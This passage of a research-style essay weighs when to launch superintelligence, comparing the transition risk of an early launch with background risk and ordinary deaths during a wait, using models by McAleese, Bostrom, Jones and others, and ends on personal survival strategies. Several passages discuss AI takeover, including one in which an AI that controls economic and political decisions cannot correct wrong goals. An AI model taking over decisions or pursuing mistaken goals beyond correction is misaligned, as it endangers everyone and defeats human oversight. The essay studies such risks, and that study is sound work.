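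McAleese's estimates clearly favor delay. He thought that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would reduce this by about one percentage point a year. He weighs this reduction against background risk. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and natural pandemics and other natural disasters add a little more. The total is about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less than the risk that a year's research removes. If the 8 percent from other technologies is spread evenly over the century, background risk rises to about 0.083 percent a year. A year's delay then raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to just under 51 percent (0.51 × 0.99917).

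Yudkowsky's estimates from 1999, by contrast, favored not waiting. He put the chance of extinction at 70 percent in 16 years, or about 7 percent a year. With the same transition risk and the same rate of research, a year's delay would have lowered the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to about 47. To justify waiting, research would have had to cut the transition risk by almost four percentage points a year. His reasoning on this point was sound, but his estimate of the background risk was far too high.

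McAleese says his two figures for AI are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't need them to be accurate. With a background risk of 0.083 percent and a transition risk of 50 percent, delay reduces total risk as long as a year's research lowers the transition risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points, one twenty-fourth of his estimate. The assumption that background risk is spread evenly over time is weaker. If a dangerous technology will arrive on a particular date, a delay that runs past that date adds most of that technology's risk at once.

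People who fear a world without superintelligence usually assume more background risk than McAleese does. The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who says the choice is between making AGI go well and waiting for the asteroid to hit. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at over 50 percent if AI never comes. The asteroid is a poor example, since Ord's figure for asteroids is about one in a million per century. Alexander's estimate is more serious. A 50 percent risk per century is about 0.7 percent a year, if all of it is counted as existential catastrophe. Even so, with a transition risk of 50 percent, a year's delay would raise total existential risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is a third of the reduction McAleese expects from the research.

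The essay replies that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years, yet no catastrophe followed, because other industries kept growing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. The movement against it did not stop demand for electricity from growing, so the world burned more coal. Both lessons fit the history, since a society that holds back one technology carries on but faces different dangers. A realistic estimate of background risk has to include those dangers.

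Researchers tend to solve the easiest safety problems first, so at some point another year removes too little risk to be worth the wait. Suppose research removes a constant share c of the remaining transition risk each year, and background risk is r a year. The best moment to go ahead is when the transition risk has fallen to

*r / (r + c)*

With r at 0.1 percent and c at 10 percent, that is about 1 percent. But a government that fears destruction in a war might put its own r at 1 percent and so go ahead at a transition risk of about 9 percent. Under Binder's condition, a new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 would lead such a government to launch at once, long before humanity as a whole should, so some of the gain in safety would be traded for an earlier launch. If more patient developers would otherwise have had time to launch something safer, the technique could increase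 the total risk.

Gan applies the same condition month by month to the last stretch before superintelligence, using inputs from the AI Futures Project. One input is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Here the danger of waiting comes from AI systems already in use. At the start, those systems are fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a month's pause for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72. From about month 16, a pause makes things worse, because the current system is dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

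Part of Yudkowsky's early position still holds. If background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, a civilisation that never has a Singularity is certain to end eventually. On the impersonal view, even a Singularity with a one-in-a-hundred chance of going well is then better than none. This is a reason to accept a dangerous Singularity once nobody can make it safer, but not while research is still removing risk faster than waiting adds it.

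### Can faster growth make civilisation safer?

Background risk also depends on technology, since vaccines lower it and engineered viruses raise it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked how speeding up all technology at once would change total risk over all time. In their simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation passes through each level once. Faster progress therefore means fewer years at each dangerous level.

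A hypothetical civilisation spends 50 years at a level where the risk is 0.1 percent a year and 50 years at a level where it is 0.5 percent, after which technology makes it permanently safe. Its chance of surviving to that point is about 74 percent. If it advances twice as fast, it spends 25 years at each level, and the chance rises to 86 percent. If it stops at the first level to avoid the second, the risk of 0.1 percent a year continues forever, and its chance of lasting survival falls to zero.

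If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to become safe because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more, so they give up more consumption to stay safe. Risk then rises and later falls, like pollution in a developing economy, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The benefit of speed can still be modest. In one of their simulations, leaping ten years ahead raises civilisation's 65 percent chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. McAleese expects a larger gain from a single year of alignment research.

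Speed does less good when the danger comes from developing new technologies, as it does in a Singularity, than when it comes from living with old ones. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. Good policy can offset some of this risk. For example, a system that tests wastewater for new pathogens protects against many biological experiments at the cost of protecting against one. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately offers no such saving.

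In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, and the result assumes that policymakers respond sensibly to danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, goes further than the paper in concluding from this result that caution should guide the direction of growth but never slow it.

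Like Ord's argument about progress, the result applies only when all technologies speed up together. The 2024 version includes a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of lasting survival falls from a positive value to zero. Funding that speeds up only AI is closer to this counterexample than to the main result.

In the discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a reader objected that if risk is low now but will peak at a very high level, stagnation might be better than further growth. Under the model, stagnation would still end in catastrophe, because any constant risk is eventually fatal. But at McAleese's 0.003 percent a year, that would take more than 30,000 years on average, and civilisation could spend some of that time looking for a safer way through the peak. Adding the 8 percent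 a century from other technologies shortens this to about 1,200 years, which is still far longer than any delay that people seriously propose.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A failed Singularity may be worse than extinction from another cause, although the case for accepting almost any Singularity depends on it being no worse. A superintelligence could keep people alive under a permanent tyranny, or create vast numbers of minds that suffer. Many writers call the danger of suffering on this scale an s-risk.

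Let a good Singularity be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose there is a chance b of an outcome that is k times as bad as a good Singularity is good. If the alternative is eventual extinction, a Singularity is worth having only if

*g > b × k*

With g at 50 percent and b at 1 percent, the worst outcome would have to be 50 times as bad as a good one is good to make extinction preferable. People who think that pleasure and pain of equal intensity cancel out may find that ratio implausibly high. Those who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would accept a far higher ratio, and would reject the gamble even if b were small. A larger future doesn't settle the question, because the resources that could support more happiness could also support suffering on the same scale.

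Safety work does not necessarily reduce this danger. In a 2021 forum discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, one participant asked whether teaching AI systems human values makes the worst outcomes more likely. A system that knows nothing about human values has no reason to bring about what people most fear, but one that has learned those values in detail also has a description of their opposite, which an error might lead it to pursue. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed but added that many other factors matter. He pointed to a proposal that developers should keep their designs as different as possible from any that could produce such an outcome, even by accident. Spending to reach a Singularity without regard to its quality raises the chances of both the best and the worst outcomes.

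Never reaching a Singularity could also end badly. In *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose worries that enforcing a permanent ban would require a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. This argument applies to one way of preventing a Singularity, and is much weaker against a delay of a few years.

### What arrival spending can still buy

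Even for people who dismiss these worst cases, spending may do little to make a Singularity more likely. At a background risk of 0.083 percent a year, the total risk before a Singularity in 2028 is less than 0.2 percentage points, and before one in 2040 it is about 1.2. Removing every background danger could not raise the chance of reaching a Singularity by more than that. Safety spending addresses a much larger risk, since even Ord's relatively low estimate for AI is 10 percentage points. The two risks are similar in size only if the background risk is as high as Alexander's figure and the Singularity arrives as late as 2040.

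Opposing a ban on AI, as Yudkowsky once planned to, counts as arrival spending only if the ban would otherwise be permanent. Opposing a temporary pause would instead bring the Singularity sooner. Preventing nuclear war is similar, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, and so would probably delay the Singularity without ruling it out. But McAleese points out that a war between great powers could also wreck cooperation and intensify the race to build AI, so part of the value of preventing one is a safer transition.

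Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger in Ord's list apart from AI. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, reports that terrorists carried out 33 known biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, killing only nine people in total. Leigh attributes the low toll to a lack of capability, but this may be changing. Researchers have already assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered. It took them roughly six months and about $100,000, and AI is making specialist knowledge easier to get.

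Leigh recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences and that laboratories tighten security. Leigh also wants governments to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, keep stockpiles, and pay for vaccine methods that work against many diseases. Screening works best against terrorists, but a state with its own scientists and materials can evade it, so Leigh also calls for stronger monitoring and international penalties. Every country benefits when one does this work, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

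Such measures would be worth having even if a Singularity never came. They also make it safer to wait. McAleese notes that reducing other existential risks could let humanity delay superintelligence when alignment needs more time. In the earlier example, where research removes 10 percent of the remaining transition risk each year, halving background risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year lowers the transition risk at which it is best to go ahead from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. That makes roughly seven more years of safety research worthwhile.

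## If only people alive today count, how much risk is an earlier arrival worth?

A few years' delay is trivial on the impersonal view, but it can decide whether people now alive reach a Singularity at all. Bostrom (2003) drew this contrast at the end of *Astronomical Waste*. He reasoned that if nobody now living will survive long enough to benefit from settling other stars, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. For the six billion people then alive, the total was 240 billion years, an enormous loss, but one he compared to poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counted only those people would treat existential risk as one of several great problems and work on whichever they could do most about.

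Bostrom then questioned the premise. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a Singularity, or a cure for aging, within present lifetimes below about 1 percent. The people it saved might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. If those years and powers don't lose their value as they accumulate, even a 1 percent chance of them is worth far more than 40 ordinary years. Safety then matters more, because extinction would destroy that chance, but speed matters too, because people have to be alive to benefit. Bostrom concluded that anyone who holds this view must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He did not calculate the tradeoff between them until 2026.

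### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, they would keep a healthy 20-year-old's death rate of about 0.07 percent a year and live for 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

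*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

The threshold hardly depends on the 40-year figure. People who have already reached 31 can expect to live past 73, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but even 50 years would lower the threshold only to 96 percent. The 1,400-year figure matters much more. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and no extra years to the rest, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77 percent.

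However, most people who want to slow AI down want to launch superintelligence later, when it is safer, rather than give it up forever.

### The best time to launch

Let *m₀* be the mortality hazard before the Singularity, *m₁* the hazard after a successful one, and *p* the transition risk if the launch happened now. As before, research removes a share *c* of the remaining transition risk each year. Waiting has two benefits. It makes success more likely by *c* × *p* a year, and success is worth 1/*m₁* years of life. People also live through the waiting time itself. The cost is that a share *m₀* of them die each year, and each of those people loses a chance 1 − *p* of living another 1/*m₁* years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

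*c × p / m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁*

Multiplying by *m₁* and rearranging gives

*p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + c)*

This closely resembles the impersonal threshold, r/(r + c), with ordinary deaths in place of background risk.

In his Appendix A, Bostrom reaches the same condition by writing expected remaining life as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If the risk today is *p₀*, the best wait is

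*t = (1/c) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + c) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Here *c* is a continuous rate, so a 10 percent fall each year means *c* = 0.105.

With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m₀* and 1/1,400 for *m₁*, and no safety progress, the threshold is 97 percent, the same as for launching now or never. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold falls to about 19 percent. At that rate of progress, a world that starts at 50 percent risk should wait almost nine and a half years. Waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though 21 percent of the people now alive die in the meantime.

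| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. Fast research removes most of the risk within a few years, while slow research removes too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. A long wait makes sense only when research moves at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high. Bostrom also models research that speeds up once the dangerous system exists and can be studied directly, which favours doing most of the waiting between building the system and launching it.

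### How many people die during the wait

Bostrom assumes that everyone alive today has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. Average remaining life still comes to 40 years because, under the same assumption, 8 percent of people now alive would live for another century.

This error does not change the 97 percent threshold, because the choice between now and never depends only on the average. But it greatly affects the best waiting time, which depends on how many people die during the wait. With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent a year, and research that removes 10 percent of the risk annually, the threshold falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

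A world that starts at a risk of 50 percent would need about 20 years to reach 6 percent. By then the people now alive would be older and dying at a higher rate, which justifies launching somewhat sooner. If their death rate had risen to 1 percent a year, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and research would lower the risk to that level in about 17 years. That is nearly twice the wait that Bostrom's hazard implies. The choice of hazard also matters when research is slow. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, replacing Bostrom's hazard lowers the threshold from 69 percent to 39 percent, so a world at 50 percent risk should wait instead of launching at once.

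Background risk, by contrast, raises the threshold, because a nuclear war during the wait would also kill people now alive. Adding 0.2 percent a year for this risk moves the threshold from about 6 percent to about 8 percent.

The same condition puts a price on speed. Bringing the Singularity forward by a year is worth an increase in transition risk of up to

*m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁*

At a risk of 50 percent, arriving a year earlier is worth 1.2 percentage points of added risk with Bostrom's hazard, and 0.3 with the actual death rate. One percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about ten months by his figures or a little over three years by the corrected ones, compared with ten million years on the impersonal view.

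### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculations so far count a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, expect life after a Singularity to be better, or dislike gambling with their lives. The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50 percent and research that removes 10 percent of it a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

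| Assumption | Acceptable risk, now or never | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 61% | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the 97 percent figure the most. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary life, so even this huge extension less than doubles the value of a life. To accept a 97 percent chance of death for a longer life, someone has to care about their own distant future almost as much as about next week. Discounting affects the best waiting time less, because it reduces the value of a launch at any date.

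Better lives after a Singularity favour an earlier launch, but even if those lives were infinitely good, the threshold in the third row would rise only to about 34 percent, because people would still have to survive the launch to enjoy them. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people prefer to wait when a Singularity offers only more years of the same quality, since most of those years are far away, but if the years would be much better, they want them to begin sooner.

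Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This lengthens the wait by less than two years. Correcting the death rate has a larger effect, lowering the threshold in the third row from 25 percent to about 15 and lengthening the wait from under seven years to about eleven.

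### The old and the young

The formula gives very different answers depending on a person's own chance of dying each year. If research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch when the transition risk falls to just under 50 percent. Someone with a 0.5 percent chance should wait until it falls to about 4 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after the Singularity, and so loses nothing by waiting as long as research is still making progress.

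If the alternative is that the singularity never arrives, age hardly affects how much risk a person could accept. A 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept a risk of almost 96 percent, and an 85-year-old with six years left could accept more than 99 percent. The conflict between generations is therefore almost entirely about when the singularity should arrive.

Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst-off favours an earlier date. The poor and the miserable have less to lose from a failed launch, and the sick and the old may not live to see a safer one. People in poor countries also have less time to wait for a safer launch. Although they are younger on average than people in rich countries, they die younger and have fewer years left.

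Who counts as worst-off is less clear when people differ in age. One view is that people with fewer years left are worse off, which gives the old priority and moves the best launch date closer. Another is that people who have lived fewer years are worse off, which gives the young priority. Bostrom argues against the second view by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

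The case for waiting is strongest if a life is complete at around 70 and further years add little. An early launch would then put something important at risk for young people and offer them much less in return. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful Singularity would remove. He notes that even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

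He also sees a danger of repeated delay if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. Each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then its successors will feel the same. He expects competition to prevent this, unless a single power or international body controls the launch.

### When the gain is wealth instead of years

Economists have reached much lower thresholds by counting what people consume. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year it is used. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people grow richer. In the model, they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

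How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. Under stronger risk aversion, well-being has a ceiling and further consumption soon adds little. People then stop after 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 percent or, if the aversion is stronger still, after 2.4 years at 2 percent. All these results depend heavily on the assumed annual risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, people should never use the AI, even under logarithmic utility.

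Jones also models a single gamble at the moment of launch, as Bostrom does. The acceptable risk is about 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, and 5 or 2 percent with the two stronger degrees of risk aversion. In those two cases, even an AI that delivered infinite consumption at once would raise the acceptable risk only to 7 and 2.6 percent. But if the AI also halved the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, the figures would rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. Additional years of life don't lose value the way additional goods do, and they are what extinction takes away. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, rounds the results to "2% or less" without longer lives and 25 percent with them, although only the most risk-averse case is as low as 2 percent.

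Bostrom's approach explains the 25 percent. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1 percent a year, so with a death rate of 1 percent, the value of future life shrinks by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of the future by a third and justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. If AI instead lowered the death rate to Bostrom's 0.07 percent, the same calculation would give 46 percent. The gap between 46 and 97 percent comes from the discount rate and Jones's lower initial death rate. The two models therefore differ less in their ethics than in how much longer they assume AI would let people live.

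They differ on whose lives count. Jones includes people not yet born, and finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. In one example, in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. This example compares launching now only with never having the longer lives, so it need not contradict Bostrom's impersonal argument. If a later launch could provide the longer lives at lower risk, future people would gain from the wait.

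The people who decide how much risk to take may view it differently from the people who bear it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. His model implies that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk, because higher consumption would improve their lives much more.

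Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, favor caution more strongly. They ask what a benevolent planner would do about an AI that takes over the main economic and political decisions and makes growth much faster. They prefer to assume that well-being has a ceiling, in which case the planner would spend a great deal on safety and might give up the technology altogether if the extinction risk could not be brought to zero. If well-being has no ceiling, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, but the planner would still spend heavily to reduce it.

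Their planner gains faster growth but no longer lives, which is much like the cautious half of Jones's results. A person who expects AI to cure aging can accept their reasoning and still reach Bostrom's conclusion. They do add one danger that a single gamble at launch omits. An AI might start with goals that suit humanity but be unable to correct them as circumstances change, so that disaster comes years later. They write the total risk as

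*p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄*

where the four probabilities are that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it cannot correct them later. If each is one half, the total is 19 percent, a third of it from the later failure. A model that counts only the first kind of failure would then understate the risk of launching.

Growiec and Prettner also doubt that people's attitudes to their own deaths show how much risk humanity should take. A person who dies may leave children, whereas extinction leaves nobody, so evolution should have made people more averse to dangers that everyone shares than to individual ones. Jones acknowledges the same difficulty. His model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but he notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

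### What people want besides a long life

This difference is at the centre of the dispute over Bostrom's paper. One reader pointed out that his formula treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 percent of humanity for certain to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, but it would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore consider the first one worse.

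Bostrom answered that 97 percent is the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as a level of risk people should accept. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery makes people's fates far more unequal. These replies explain why somemight reject the lottery, but they do not show that the gamble with everyone's life is any better. His more complex models also treat the two alike, and they often favour launching at risks of 20 percent or more.

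Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper considers people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects that an ordinary person, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people often misjudge their own interests, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to act on that reply when everyone's life is at stake. He thinks that building superintelligence should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

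He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself free to say that he was only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom does state this limit clearly, and he warns that the results do not by themselves support any policy. But Häggström's complaint is partly that Bostrom published the analysis that favours speed first, at a time when the people building AI could use it to justify what they were already doing, and left the impersonal analysis for later.

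The paper covers some of what people want for others. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. The wish that humanity should continue isn't offset in this way. He replied to critics that it belongs in an analysis of the impersonal view. That seems too quick, because many people alive today hold this wish, and a view that counts only their interests could still include it.

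A little concern for future generations considerably lowers the risk worth accepting. Another reader modified Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, that sacrifice allows a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. A modest sacrifice reduces the risk this much because, near the best date for people now alive, each extra year of waiting shortens their life expectancy only slightly.

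Defenders and critics of the paper disagree about whether people have this concern. Defenders pointed to falling birth rates and to governments that leave large debts to later generations. Bostrom argued that states behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible people equally. Critics cited rules for storing nuclear waste safely for centuries. The critics' case is easier to make, because people can care far less about the future than about themselves and still object to human extinction.

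Some readers complained that Bostrom considers medical progress without superintelligence but never estimates how likely it is. He agrees that such progress could transform the result. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most of them would expect to be alive then. He thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but a substantial chance of a breakthrough would still be a reason to wait.

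Critics also noted that death is the worst outcome in his models. If the owners of a superintelligence used it to keep everyone else in servitude, longer lives would make the result worse. Accounting for such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk for people alive today, just as it does on the impersonal view.

### Does delay kill?

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, often cite the 170,000 people who die each day and argue that if superintelligence would have saved them, anyone who delays it is responsible for their deaths. One participant in the debate compared a government that enforces a pause to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Others answered that failing to provide a cure differs from causing a disease, and that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery. The surgeon analogy fits a compulsory pause better than the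 scientist analogy does, because a pause stops people who would otherwise have gone ahead. But a surgeon's operation endangers only the patient who needs it, whereas launching superintelligence endangers everyone.

Even if harming people is no worse than failing to help them, the number of people who die each day is not enough to decide whether to launch earlier. At a transition risk of 50 percent, launching a day earlier saves an expected 85,000 of the 170,000 people who would die that day, because the launch fails half the time. If research is removing 10 percent of the risk a year, losing a day of research also raises the chance that all eight billion people die by about 0.014 percentage points, which is an expected 1.1 million deaths. On these figures, the earlier launch causes about thirteen expected deaths for each one it prevents.

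At a transition risk of 5 percent, the comparison reverses, because the earlier launch saves an expected 160,000 people and loses about 110,000. Launching earlier is also better at a higher risk if a delay would produce almost no safety research. The accelerationist argument therefore depends on believing either that the transition is already fairly safe or that waiting won't make it much safer.

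## What can a person buy to live until the Singularity?

The best launch date for people now alive depends on how fast they die, and anyone can spend money to lower their own chance of dying. How much this helps depends on their age and how far away the Singularity is.

The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows how many of every 100,000 Americans would reach each age at the death rates of 2023. Of 84,544 men alive at 60, for example, 71,916 reach 70, so 14.9 percent die in between. The same calculation gives the chance of dying before a Singularity at three different dates:

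| Age now | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 10 years | Arrival in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, men | 0.7% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 30, women | 0.3% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 60, men | 3.6% | 15% | 77% |
| 60, women | 2.3% | 10% | 67% |
| 85, men | 28% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 85, women | 22% | 75% | almost 100% |

These figures average over healthy and sick people, and they assume that medicine makes no progress for 30 years.

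Spending on survival can never raise a person's chance of seeing superintelligence by more than the percentage in the table. If superintelligence arrives in three years, a 30-year-old man who made himself invulnerable would raise his chance by less than one percentage point, while an 85-year-old man would raise his by 28. Halving the death rate over a ten-year wait would raise the younger man's chance from 97.5 to 98.7 percent, and the older man's from 18 to a little over 40. Over a 30-year wait, even halving it would save hardly any 85-year-olds.

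Because nobody knows when the Singularity will come, much of the risk of dying first lies in the chance that it comes late. Suppose a 60-year-old man thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it comes in three years, a 30 percent chance that it takes ten and a 20 percent chance that it takes thirty. His chance of dying first is about 22 percent, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the thirty-year case. So even someone who expects the Singularity soon has reason to prepare for a long wait.

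### Medicine and avoided danger

Bostrom notes that external causes, such as accidents, account for most deaths among people in their early twenties. The gap between men's and women's death rates gives some idea of how much caution could help. In the life table, a 30-year-old man is 2.4 times as likely to die within a year as a woman of the same age. If he faced her death rates, his chance of dying in the next ten years would fall from 2.5 to 1.2 percent. Young people can get much of the available benefit cheaply by wearing a seat belt, never driving drunk and getting help for depression or addiction.

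The benefits of healthy habits often come later in life. Richard Doll and colleagues, who followed male British doctors for 50 years, found in 2004 that smokers died about ten years younger than people who had never smoked. Quitting at 30 avoided nearly all of that loss, and quitting at 60 gained about three years. For a 30-year-old, most of the benefit of quitting comes decades later, so it adds little to the chance of reaching a Singularity in 2036. But someone who keeps smoking because they expect a Singularity by then could lose about ten years of life if the forecast is wrong.

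Older people can gain more, and sooner. SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015, assigned 9,361 people aged 50 or over with high blood pressure to either a standard blood pressure target or a lower one. Over about three years, the death rate was 27 percent lower in the group with the lower target. The same reduction would cut a 60-year-old man's chance of dying within ten years from 15 percent to about 11, and an 85-year-old man's chance of dying within three years from 28 percent to about 21. The people in the trial had an unusually high risk of heart disease, so most others would gain less.

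The economist Robin Hanson doubts that medicine in general does much good. In *We Agree*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that people who get more of it don't seem healthier on average. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s and randomly assigned American families to free or partly paid care, supports him. People with free care used considerably more care but were hardly healthier. The main exceptions included poor patients with high blood pressure, which fits SPRINT's result. Someone who wants to survive should therefore buy treatments that have reduced deaths in trials, rather than more medical care of every kind.

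### Living until better therapies arrive

In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman proposed a more ambitious plan. It has three stages, which they call bridges, and each of the first two only has to keep people alive until the next is ready. The first is diet, exercise, medical tests and large numbers of supplements. The second is biotechnology that would slow or reverse aging, and the third is nanotechnology and AI that would rebuild the body.

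The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made a similar argument the same year in *Escape Velocity*. The title refers to the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The first therapies would not have to cure aging, because if they gave a 60-year-old 20 more healthy years, researchers would have 20 years to develop the next ones.

That is far faster than medicine has ever progressed. James Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived country had risen by about three months a year since 1840. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen more slowly since 1990.

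The life table shows why treating one disease at a time is unlikely to be enough. Between 60 and 90, a man's chance of dying each year doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that halved it would only give him the risk of a man eight years younger. To keep his risk constant, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year. If this began when he was 60, he could expect to live another 88 years. If it began when he was 85, his chance of dying would stay at 9 percent a year, and he could expect to live only about another 11 years. The very old need treatments that make them younger, because holding their risk constant would not keep them alive for long.

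No trial has yet shown that a drug makes people live longer by slowing aging. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, healthy adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice, for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. Researchers on DO-HEALTH, a trial in older Europeans, reported in 2025 that three years of omega-3 supplements slowed some chemical measures of aging by three or four months, but this does not show that people who take them will live longer.

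A more radical approach, partial reprogramming, switches on genes that return old cells to a more youthful state. In January 2026 American regulators allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin testing it in people with damaged optic nerves. Success could show that the method works in one human tissue, but would provide little evidence about its effect on lifespan.

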